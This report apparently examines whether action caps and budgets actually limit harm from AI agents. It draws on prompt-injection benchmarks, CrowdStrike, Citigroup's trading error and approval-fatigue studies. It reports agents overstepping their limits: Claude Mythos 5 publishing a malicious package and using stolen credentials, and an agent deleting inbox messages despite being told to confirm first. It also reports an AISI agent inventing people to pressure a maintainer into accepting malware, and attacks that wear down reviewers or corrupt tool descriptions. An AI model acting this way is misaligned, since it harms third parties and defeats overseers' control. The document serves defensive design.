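Read-only actions also need careful rating. In Owiredu-Ashley's tests, 14 of the assistant's 24 tools could only read, and the grading program automatically rated them L0. Under that rule, the program would have treated reading the internal Medicare files as harmless and flagged only the test file the agent created. An operator whose agent can see confidential data should rate unauthorised reading above L0.

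### What the scale found in tests

Owiredu-Ashley applied the scale to 410 runs of AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The runs cost less than $15 in total, or under four cents each on average.

Of the four models, only GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper one, did anything harmful. In one part of the study, it had a defence called spotlighting, which puts markers around outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions.

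| GPT-4o mini | No defence (50 runs) | Spotlighting (50 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful | 48% | 40% |
| L0 | 15 runs | 19 runs |
| L3 | 4 | 4 |
| L4 | 30 | 24 |
| L5 | 0 | 1 |
| L6 | 1 | 2 |

The success rate fell, but the number of runs at the two highest levels rose from one to three. The sample is too small to support Owiredu-Ashley's conclusion that the attacks the defence failed to stop became more dangerous. If spotlighting had no effect, four severe runs would still split at least this unevenly about 60% of the time. The fall in the success rate was four runs out of 50, so it could also be chance.

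Another defence removed dangerous tools, including the one for sending email, and the attack success rate measured by AgentDojo fell from 40% to zero. But in one of the 55 defended runs, the agent sent the attacker's message by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. AgentDojo checked for an email, so it counted the attack as a failure. Even a single run is enough to show that removing the email tool left another way to send the message. An operator who caps emails at zero but doesn't limit calendar invitations has the same gap.

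The study has one author and covers one test suite and one kind of attack. Only one of the 24 tools could produce an L5 action by itself, so the evidence about the highest levels is especially limited.

Owiredu-Ashley also had three language models grade 188 of the runs, and they agreed with the grading program 86% to 97% of the time. But all three graded every L6 run as L4, because they identified the worst single action and missed the escalation. An operator who has a model review an agent's logs should therefore check separately for escalating sequences of actions.

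## Single messages and code changes whose effects spread

An AI agent that lacks permission to delete a database can still get it deleted by sending a message or code change to a person or computer that has that permission. When an employee follows a harmful emailed instruction, or a customer's computer installs a harmful update, the recipient does the damage with its own permissions, and the agent's usage meter records only the sending of the message or update.

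The damage from one such act is roughly

number of recipients who act on it × average harm to each

When the effects of a message or code change spread, the sender's budget limits neither the scale nor the severity of the harm. One email can reach a whole mailing list, and one software update can reach millions of separate targets, so either can do harm on a large scale while using a single unit of a cap.

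### One faulty file at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's security software runs on its customers' computers, and the company regularly sends it small files that define which suspicious behaviour to look for. On 19 July 2024 one of these files contained an error that crashed the Windows machines that loaded it.

The CrowdStrike incident shows how much damage one small file can do when many computers install it automatically, though AI didn't cause it. A CrowdStrike executive testified that AI made no decision in the release, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024).

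According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the file held configuration data, not program code. CrowdStrike released it at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. A bug in an automatic check had let the file through. CrowdStrike was also more confident because four earlier files of the same type had worked as expected. But four successes are very weak evidence, because if each file has the same independent chance of failing, they rule out only failure rates above about 60% (with 97.5% confidence).

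Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. If they crashed at a steady rate, about 109,000 crashed each minute, so withdrawing the file within one minute would still have been too late for over 100,000 machines. Withdrawing the file also didn't repair the machines that had already crashed. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers and experts to help customers restore their services.

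*CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500*, an analysis by the insurance company Parametrix, puts the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Insurers expected to pay much less. Fortune (2024) reports two estimates of insured losses, $300 million to $1 billion and $400 million to $1.5 billion.

Dividing Parametrix's figure by Microsoft's gives about $635 per machine. The real average would be higher if both estimates are right, because Parametrix leaves out every victim outside the Fortune 500. Still, a large company could easily absorb that loss on one computer, and the total was so high because the same file went to so many machines.

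A rate limit would only have reduced the number of chances to make a mistake. CrowdStrike was releasing 10 to 12 of these updates a day, each to all its customers in one session. With a limit of one a day, faulty files would have been rarer, but each would have crashed just as many machines. Customers would also have waited longer for protection against new attacks. CrowdStrike instead decided to send each update to a small group of machines first, which limits how far one bad file can spread.

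A company that lets an AI agent publish updates gives the agent the same reach. Writing a short configuration file might cost a few cents, whether ten or ten million machines install it.

### The package that Claude Mythos 5 published

In 2026 an AI agent did publish harmful code, with much milder results. The first account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026.

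Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on an exercise in which the model had to break into a fictional company's systems. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In its attempt to solve the exercise, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed.

The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, including a scanner at a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's access credentials to the agent, which used them to get into more of the company's systems. According to Anthropic, the agent "did not even know the company existed" when it uploaded the package.

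In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic wrote that all 15 systems probably belonged to security vendors that were deliberately testing new packages in isolated environments. This helps explain why the harm was so limited. The same package could have done much more harm on 15 developers' own computers with customers' passwords stored on them. Even among the security vendors, though, one leaked credentials that gave the agent access to a live database.

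In July, Anthropic described the incident as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the model had believed it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had instead concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and reckless, and that the model had disregarded considerable evidence that it was on the real internet.

A cap of 1,000 actions would have ended the run before the agent published the package. The agent took 1,881 actions in total and published only after about 1,400, having spent most of the session trying to get the accounts it needed. The session's time limit did help, because it ended the run while the agent was preparing another malicious package.

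This protection works only if the agent has to search for a way to publish. A coding agent whose job includes releasing packages already has an account, so it could publish a harmful package within its first few actions.

The agent collected and used the stolen credentials in roughly actions 1,456 to 1,560. A cap of 1,450 actions would have kept it out of the vendor's database, but the package would already have been public, and other people's computers could have kept installing it after the agent stopped.

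### Advice that one person follows

Code can run as soon as a computer installs it, but a message does harm only if somebody acts on it. The damage from a message therefore depends heavily on who acts and what they can do.

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells two people that they can safely take a second dose of a medicine. Each answer costs a twentieth of a cent to generate, and the operator's meter records 50 tokens each time. One person checks the packet and ignores the advice. The other, who is ill, alone and inclined to trust the chatbot, takes the second dose and ends up in hospital.

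A cap of ten messages a day for each user doesn't affect the first answer. It might even make matters worse, because the blocked eleventh message could have mentioned a new symptom and got the advice corrected. An operator who imposes such a cap should at least ensure that users who reach it can still get urgent help.

A cap per user also doesn't limit the number of people harmed. If the chatbot makes the same mistake for everyone, 10,000 people can each ask once and get the wrong answer without any of them coming near the cap. A cap on the total number of answers would reduce the number of victims, but it would also turn away people with harmless questions.

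### Dangerous technical information

Some technical answers could help a person make a weapon. The operator can delete the conversation and close the user's account, but it can't take back a copy the user has already made. A cap on later messages doesn't remove that copy or stop the user from passing it to someone better able to use it.

One answer may not be enough to cause a catastrophe, because somebody still has to do the practical work, which may be much harder than getting the information.

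*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with such work. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience were given five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. They worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours each. All of them could use the internet, but only about half, chosen at random, could use AI. That half had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

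The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 each over the average attendance of 37 sessions. This much help did not measurably increase the number of people who finished. It would be surprising if a single answer did more for the same beginners.

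The trial offers some clues about why AI didn't help more. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show hand movements or what healthy cells look like. The models also often made technical errors in one of the core tasks, which a beginner may not know enough to recognise.

But so few people finished that the estimate is very uncertain, and the trial can't rule out that AI helped. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to raising it 2.6-fold. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

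Some results suggested a benefit. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others. A pooled analysis that the researchers designed afterwards estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty, from 0.74 to 2.62, included 1, which would mean no effect.

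One answer could be much more valuable to somebody who has the laboratory skills and is missing a single fact. The trial can't rule this out because it deliberately recruited beginners. Even without that restriction, a trial of this size may be too small to include such a person. If one person in 1,000 could make serious use of an answer, a random group of 77 would have only about a 7% chance of including one, while a public chatbot with millions of users would have thousands of them.

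Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. But the trial was easier than real life in some ways, because it provided an equipped laboratory and materials and didn't require participants to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project.

The trial also suggests that a cap on running costs would do little here. The heaviest user of AI went through 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would cost at most $14 at the price of $10 per million used earlier, so a budget of 50 cents a day would hardly have restricted anyone. Heavier use didn't predict success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check, though that estimate was also imprecise.

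### Messages that someone with authority acts on

A message can do far more damage when the recipient can move money, unlock an account or approve code. Suppose an agent has no payment tool but can email a finance director to say that a supplier's bank details have changed. If the director believes it, the $400,000 payment for the next invoice goes to the wrong account. The agent's payout limit of zero doesn't prevent this, because the director makes the payment.

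An operator who looks only at an agent's tools to work out what it can do will miss this. They also need to know who reads the agent's messages and what those people can approve by themselves.

Disclosing a secret, such as a password, can give the recipient authority they didn't have before. For example, in the Mythos 5 incident, the security vendor's scanner disclosed credentials, and the agent received them. The disclosure was probably tiny compared with the agent's 1,881 actions, but without it the agent could not have entered the vendor's database by that route.

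### AISI's 122 runs

In July 2026, during its own tests, AISI found an agent trying to persuade someone with authority. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted simulated cyberattacks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them directed at real people.

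| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. Maintainers decide which changes such a project accepts. The agent invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer into approving its code, but the maintainer refused.

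According to SC Media, a man named Sinan Can Demir helped the maintainer by warning that the proposed change contained malware, and the agent then tried to discredit him from a second account. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), a suspicious outsider tested the code in an isolated environment. The agent briefly gained access to that environment, and it might have reached the outsider's files if they had run the code on an ordinary computer.

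AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". A less careful maintainer could have accepted the same code, and it would then have reached everyone who installed the new version.

Luck largely determined how many people would have been affected. According to the diagram's caption, the agent seems to have picked the project because it mistakenly thought the project was connected with the exercise. A similar mistake could have led it to a project with millions of users.

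### More attempts, more chances of success

Caps still make these harms less likely, because an agent that can approach more people is more likely to find one who agrees. Suppose one maintainer in 50 would accept a certain piece of malicious code. An agent that approaches a single maintainer has a 2% chance of success. If it approaches 50, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is about 64%. A cap of five approaches reduces that to about 10%. As with the $2 million database, the cap doesn't make the harm smaller if it happens.

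We can't infer the real success rate from the 19 actions in AISI's tests, because most came from one agent's sustained effort and so were not separate tests of whether people would resist. Repeated pressure on one person also differs from approaching 50 strangers. A maintainer who has just rejected malware will be more suspicious of the next request, but the agent can learn from the refusal and change its story.

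A time limit could have cut this effort short. The timeline Willison reproduces for the most serious case covers 34.5 hours, so a ten-hour limit would have prevented the last 24.5 hours of activity. It would also have partly compensated for the slow detection. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security team didn't detect it until 28 July. The team then stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

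Limits on each run work less well if agents can build on each other's progress. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. An operator who ends a run at its limit therefore also has to close any accounts the agent opened and remove what it published, or the next agent can start from there with a full budget.

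## How to limit the damage one action can do

An operator can cap the loss from one action by restricting what the action can reach or by making its effects reversible. The seven controls below help with this. It makes sense to apply them in roughly the order listed, because the first ones, unlike approval requests, work even when nobody is watching.

### Removing the permission

An agent that answers questions about a database needs to read it but not delete anything from it, so a read-only access key prevents any loss from deletion.

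The operator has to remove the permission in the system that holds the data, because an instruction to the agent isn't a reliable substitute. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. OWASP likewise advises that the downstream system, rather than the language model, should decide whether to allow an action.

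Removing permissions can make an agent useless. *RATION* tested a defence called Tool Filter, which picks a fixed set of tools from the user's request before the agent sees any outside material. On AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks that the agent has to plan as it goes, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed none of the users' tasks. On a larger benchmark, DTap, the agent completed 27.3% of tasks under attack with the filter and 65.7% without it. An operator who knows the agent's job well should choose tools better than an automatic filter does, but these results help explain why people grant broad permissions.

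A control on an action fails if the agent can do the same thing another way. The PocketOS agent used a key it found in an unrelated file, so an operator also has to remove any keys from the files an agent can read.

### Narrowing the permission to named targets

If an agent needs a permission for its work, the operator can restrict that permission to particular targets. The operator might let the agent email only one customer, or delete files only in a folder of temporary copies. In OWASP's example, an assistant that recommends products can read the products table but no other tables. The agent can then destroy or reveal only what those targets contain.

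A tool that accepts free-form commands undermines this, because one permission covers everything a command can do. OWASP suggests replacing such a tool with a more specific one, such as a tool that only writes files. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had created a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Some of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything.

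Narrow permissions take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating the agent's tools as safe but laborious, since somebody has to configure each new capability. Agents can also choose broader permissions than a task needs. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. An automated check caught the mismatch.

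Narrowing doesn't help when the named target is the valuable one. A payroll agent restricted to the payroll table can still wreck the payroll.

### Limiting the amount

If each transfer is limited to $200, one transfer can't lose more than $200. The same kind of limit can apply to how many records one command may delete or how many people one email may reach.

An operator can choose the limit by looking at past work. If 99 invoices in 100 are below $2,000, the agent can pay those itself and leave the other one to a person, which is little work for them.

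An agent can get around a per-action limit by splitting a large action into small ones. A fraudster who wants $400,000 and faces a limit of $2,000 per payment needs 200 payments, which an agent could make within minutes. The limit also has to use the right unit. A maximum of 100 shares per order does little to limit an order's value if one share can cost $10 or $10,000.

### Keeping copies the agent can't reach

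If the operator can restore what the agent destroyed, the loss from a deletion is roughly

cost of restoring the data + cost of the outage + cost of redoing the work since the last backup

Suppose a firm backs up its database every hour. Restoring it takes two hours and $1,500 of staff time, each hour of outage costs $1,250, and re-entering up to an hour of lost records costs at most $1,000. The maximum loss from deleting the database is $5,000, even if the data would cost $2 million to replace without a backup.

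This figure holds only if the agent cannot also delete the backups. The firm should keep them in a separate account whose password never appears on the agent's computer, and it should practise restoring them, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

Backups work badly against slow damage. If an agent has been corrupting customer addresses for six weeks and the firm keeps its backups for a month, every copy contains errors. Restoring a backup also doesn't return money that has been sent or recall an email.

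*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, recommends checkpoints and rollback for an agent's other actions as well as for its code. Developers could then undo unwanted effects instead of having to catch every problem beforehand.

### Delaying the action

An operator can delay actions that can't be undone. The system could keep a disk for several days after a request to delete it, or hold emails to new outside addresses for an hour. If somebody cancels the action in time, the loss is close to zero.

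The delay should depend on when people are at work. With a 48-hour delay, a deletion at 6 p.m. on Friday becomes final at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone returns to the office. To cover a long weekend that ends at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the delay has to be at least 87 hours. The system also has to notify someone, preferably through a channel the agent can't read or delete from. The agent must not be able to shorten the delay.

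Legitimate work has to wait as well, which is tolerable for deleting old disks but not for blocking a stolen credit card.

### Asking a person to approve

Human approval suits rare, irreversible actions that the agent needs to take, such as signing a contract. It protects against harm only if the approver reads and understands the request. Several studies from 2026 suggest that people often don't.

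Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That could mean that nearly all the requests are safe, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

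The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real developers. Anthropic also published the results to support a product change that made an automated reviewer the default. But even if real developers were three times as careful, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

Yan found a similar problem among people outside the software industry. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. When participants had to decide on every action, they blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones, but 12 of 34 people approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet. Fatigue is unlikely to explain these approvals after so few requests, and some people may have thought the deletion was helpful.

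Another group in the same study set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, mostly because people approved such actions when asked. Yan didn't assign everyone in this group at random, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. The "never" rules blocked every action they covered, which is a good reason to remove permissions before relying on approval.

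*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

Asking a reviewer to approve more requests can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds. By the three-hundredth, the second reviewer is tired and likely to approve a malicious action that the first would have caught. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind researchers, who anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

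A cap on approval requests is useful because it gives the reviewer time to read each one. If an operator allows at most five a day, the other controls have to deal with everything else. The agent should stop when it reaches the cap rather than carry on without approval.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. It recommends that approval requests make clear whether the action is reversible, and that software not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. It also recommends letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, an agent that can't get approval to delete a disk might try emptying the database on it instead.

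Anthropic's automated reviewer, which doesn't tire, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, regardless of session length. But it missed 116, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Better review makes harm less likely, but it doesn't reduce the damage a missed command can do.

### Releasing changes in stages

Staged release limits the damage from an action that reaches many targets. Suppose an agent publishes a faulty update to 10 million computers, and each crash costs $635, as in the rough estimate for the CrowdStrike outage. If every computer crashes, the total is $6.35 billion. If the update goes to 1,000 computers first and the release stops when they crash, the total is $635,000.

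The first group has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If the fault crashes one computer in 10,000, a group of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one that crashes. If none does, the full release would crash about 1,000 computers. The pause between stages also has to be long enough for the harm to appear. The drawback is that everyone outside the first group has to wait, even for urgent security fixes.

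*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that help run networks and IT systems. It recommends staged releases with set conditions for reversing a change, along with permitted tools, independent checks and budgets that match the agent's authority. The review found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or carry out repairs, so operators have less research to rely on for the agents that most need these controls.

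### What RATION measured

*RATION*, by researchers at Perplexity and Purdue University, provides some of the best evidence on how limits on single actions compare with limits on totals. It describes a system that protects agents from prompt injection.

Before each task, a language model extracts any limits stated in the user's request. "At most $200 per transfer" is a per-action limit, and "at most three emails" is a cumulative one. The model also assigns the request to a category of similar tasks. Each category has a list of permitted tools, along with thresholds for total tool calls, calls that change data or contact someone, and tokens. The researchers set each threshold at the 95th percentile of earlier runs without attacks. Ordinary program code then checks every tool call against these limits, so an attacker can't get an exception by persuading the model.

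The researchers switched on these controls one at a time and counted how often attacks succeeded.

| Controls in use | Successful attacks, AgentDyn | User tasks completed under attack, AgentDyn | Successful attacks, DTap telecom tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% | 42.3% |
| Explicit rules for single actions | 22.4% | 59.4% | 17.2% |
| Explicit totals added | 9.1% | 63.0% | 14.7% |
| List of permitted tools added | 5.9% | 63.6% | 6.4% |
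| Thresholds on calls and tokens added | 1.4% | 57.3% | 6.4% |

The rules for single actions made the biggest difference on both sets of tasks, partly because they came first and had the most attacks left to stop. They also include rules about who may receive an email, not only limits on amounts.

The thresholds in the last row most resemble an ordinary cap. On AgentDyn, they stopped about three quarters of the remaining attacks, but the agent completed fewer of the users' tasks. On the telecom tasks, they stopped no further attacks.

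These thresholds are also less strict than a real cap. When the agent reaches one, the system holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises the threshold by half. After five interruptions, the threshold is about 7.6 times the original.

The AgentDyn results may overstate the benefit for current systems. The researchers ran those tests on GPT-4.1, an older model, because GPT-5.4 resisted every AgentDyn attack without any defence. They ran the telecom tasks on GPT-5.4, so those results are a better guide to current systems.

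All these percentages measure how often attacks succeed, not how severe they are. A theft of $5 and a theft of $5 million each count as one success. If a per-action limit reduced every theft from $10,000 to $200 without preventing any, the percentages would stay the same, although the victims would lose 98% less.

The system also doesn't check what the agent tells the user. When attackers adapted their methods to the system, their success rate on the telecom tasks rose to between 12% and 16%. In one case, the attacker altered a tool's description so that the agent reported a $75.89 bill as $80. The system permitted every tool call, and the harm was in the agent's answer. Restoring the original tool descriptions before each run cut the success rate to 1.2%.

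### When permitted actions add up

A series of harmless actions can do serious harm. In *RATION*'s example, an attacker plants instructions in a log that make an agent restart a service again and again. The agent has permission to restart it, and one restart does little damage, but repeated restarts keep the service unavailable.

If each restart takes the service down for one minute, a per-action limit can't shorten that outage, and an agent that restarts the service every minute can still keep it down all day. A cumulative limit of three restarts a day caps the downtime from restarts at three minutes a day. A system therefore needs both per-action and cumulative limits.

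Some harms depend on which actions an agent combines rather than how many it takes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. For example, an agent may have permission to read the customer list and to email a supplier, but not to email the list to the supplier. One read and one email are well within any quota or spending cap. The operator needs a rule that connects the two actions, such as blocking outside emails for the rest of a task once the agent has read customer data.

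### The market access rule

Stockbrokers in the United States already have to limit both single orders and totals under the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010. The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through them.

The rule requires controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it exceeds appropriate limits on price or size, or appears to duplicate another order. The controls must also reject an order that would push total exposure past a preset credit or capital threshold, for each customer and for the broker itself.

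A firm needs a limit on the total as well as on the size of each order. Knight Capital's average trade was for about 100 shares, so a limit on order size would probably have let nearly all of its orders through. With only a limit on the total, a firm with a threshold of $50 million could lose most of it through one mistyped order.

The SEC lets each broker set the numbers. But the broker must review the limits regularly and have direct and exclusive control over them, so a customer can't raise its own. Similarly, an AI agent and anyone who can give it instructions must not be able to edit the agent's limits.

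### Citigroup's trading error

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup had several controls, and only some worked. The figures here come from notices that two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, published in May 2024.

The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the dollar value. Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of the resulting basket of shares. The other $189 billion went to a program that sells large orders in small pieces over the day. It had sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order.

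The shares Citigroup sold were worth about 24 times what the trader meant to sell, though this does not measure the firm's loss. The regulators fined the firm almost £62 million in total.

The trader had seen a pop-up warning that contained 711 alerts, but could dismiss it without scrolling down to read them all. No AI was involved, but this is the same weakness as in the approval studies. Citigroup staff who monitored trading were also too slow to escalate the alerts they received.

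Citigroup had no hard limit on the value of the whole basket. A maximum of $1 billion would have allowed orders 17 times as large as the intended one and rejected the mistaken one outright.

The program that sold the shares in pieces acted as a rate limit and kept more than 99% of the $189 billion off the market. A rate limit could help because the program had split one enormous order into many small sales. If it had sent the whole order at once, the trader would have had nothing left to cancel.

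### The database with a $5,000 maximum

The backups described above limit each loss of the $2 million database to $5,000. This table shows the worst possible day, when every action the agent takes causes the maximum loss.

| Maximum loss per action | 1,000 actions a day | 100 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $2 billion | $200 million |
| $5,000 | $5 million | $500,000 |

In both rows, the cap cuts the loss on the worst day to a tenth. That hardly matters in the first row, because losing $200 million would ruin a firm that can't survive losing $2 million. In the second row, the firm could have a bad year instead of going bankrupt.

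Even without a cap, the $5,000 maximum cuts the expected loss from $7.3 million a year to about $18,000.

These worst cases assume that every action causes a separate loss, for example because the agent manages many databases. If it manages only one, and each restoration takes two hours, it can destroy the database at most 12 times a day. That would cost $60,000, and a cap of 100 actions wouldn't reduce the loss.

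A cumulative limit on the dangerous action works better than a cap on all actions. If only deletions can cause a loss, and the firm allows the agent two a day, the most it can lose in a day is $10,000. The agent can still take as many other actions as its work requires.

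## How to judge a cap offered as proof that an AI system is bounded

A company selling an AI agent might call it bounded because it can use only $20 of computing a day. Whether a customer or regulator should accept that claim depends on what "bounded" means, and advocates of bounded AI don't all define it the same way. Some propose a bounded-operation requirement, a rule that a developer must state and demonstrate limits on what an AI system can do.

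### ControlAI's condition of no unbounded AIs

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns against developing superintelligence. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, set four safety conditions, which the blogger starship006 (2024) lists: no AIs improving AIs, no AIs that can break out of their environment, no unbounded AIs, and a limit on general intelligence that keeps AIs below superhuman level at general tasks.

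ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government, explains the third condition, that nobody should develop or deploy an AI system without "a robust safety case" about its capabilities of concern. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a briefing for the UK, has almost the same wording. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* goes further and proposes that companies demonstrate that an AI will not use forbidden capabilities before they run it.

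Under this definition, a system is unbounded if nobody can make a convincing case about it, even if it has never done anything dangerous. ControlAI puts the burden of proof on developers because they "grow" advanced AI without understanding how it works or how to control it.

The two briefings don't define "robust", and they leave the choice of thresholds and capabilities to a board of experts. starship006 thinks the condition is reasonable but objects to the ban on AIs improving AIs, partly because the line between a major and a minor contribution is unclear. Developers could similarly object that "robust" is unclear.

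ControlAI wants developers to get a licence for training runs above 10^25 FLOP, but its proposed ban on dangerous capabilities also applies to models below that threshold, so it doesn't treat a compute limit as proof of safety. The threshold determines who needs a licence, and staying under it doesn't show that a model is bounded.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft law for the UK, makes the same distinction. Designated suppliers of computing power would have to record who gets it and report on their capacity. Its ban would cover any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police.

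Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in September 2026. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from outside the government very rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government won't support the bill but is exploring narrower measures. A similar American proposal also focuses on what systems can do. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Senator Sanders's office, describes an agency that would monitor advanced AI for dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and supervise their removal.

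### Bounded AI at Convergence Analysis

The research group Convergence Analysis defines boundedness by a system's effects. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz describes Bounded AI as AI that can have large effects, but only within a chosen domain and under constraints that prevent large damage there. For example, an AI surgeon would simulate each movement before making it and defer to a human surgeon when uncertainty and stakes were both high.

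Mateusz assesses a system by asking how far its effects are bounded and whether people can interrupt them, both inside and outside the domain. We can infer little about the effects from a cap on running costs, but the cap can make them easier to interrupt by slowing the system down. Interruption only works, though, if people notice the harm while they can still keep it from becoming unacceptable.

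For safety, the post's four worked examples rely on checks before risky actions, restricted access, extensive tests, and keeping certain abilities out of the system, and none relies on a budget. Mateusz also cites an older proposal by the researcher Eric Drexler, in which an AI service delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. A $20 budget limits the resources, but the results need a separate limit.

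Bounded AI may be hard to build. Mateusz calls a domain high-risk if the abilities that make a system useful there are hard to separate from those that cause unacceptable damage. Paying invoices has this problem on a small scale, since paying a fraudster takes the same ability as paying a supplier. Mateusz was optimistic partly because of the gap, in early 2025, between what models knew and what they could do in practice, but he warned that it might not last. AISI's later tests, in which models took over whole practice networks, suggest that the gap has narrowed.

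### Resource budgets as safety limits

The best argument for counting a budget as a real bound comes from *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It defines a bounded agent as one with limits on at least one of information, computation, authority, and affordances (the actions open to it). The abstract explicitly includes "resource budgets".

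One argument for limiting each agent's abilities is that many harms need several abilities at once. An agent that can read private data, take in text from strangers and send messages could be tricked into leaking secrets. If three separate agents do these jobs, the secret has to pass between them, where the operator can check or block it. Tight limits also leave an agent fewer ways to exploit a badly specified goal.

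This is a good argument for dividing up access, and limits on computation may help when harm requires a long search. But under the paper's definition, an agent with a $20 budget and unlimited access to a bank account counts as bounded, because one of the four things is limited. Hyland and colleagues don't claim that such an agent is safe. They write that "a weak executor with excessive permissions may be dangerous", and that a system can be unsafe even if every part stays within its own limits.

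A budget limits damage only if the damage depends on the resource. Suppose no act can do more than k dollars of damage for each dollar it costs to run. A budget of B dollars then limits the total damage to

k × B

For a runaway model bill, k (the damage per dollar spent) is 1, so a $20 cap limits the damage to $20. For a forged invoice that costs 5 cents to process and loses the firm $400,000, k is at least 8 million. The same cap allows at least $160 million of damage, probably far more than the firm has in the bank.

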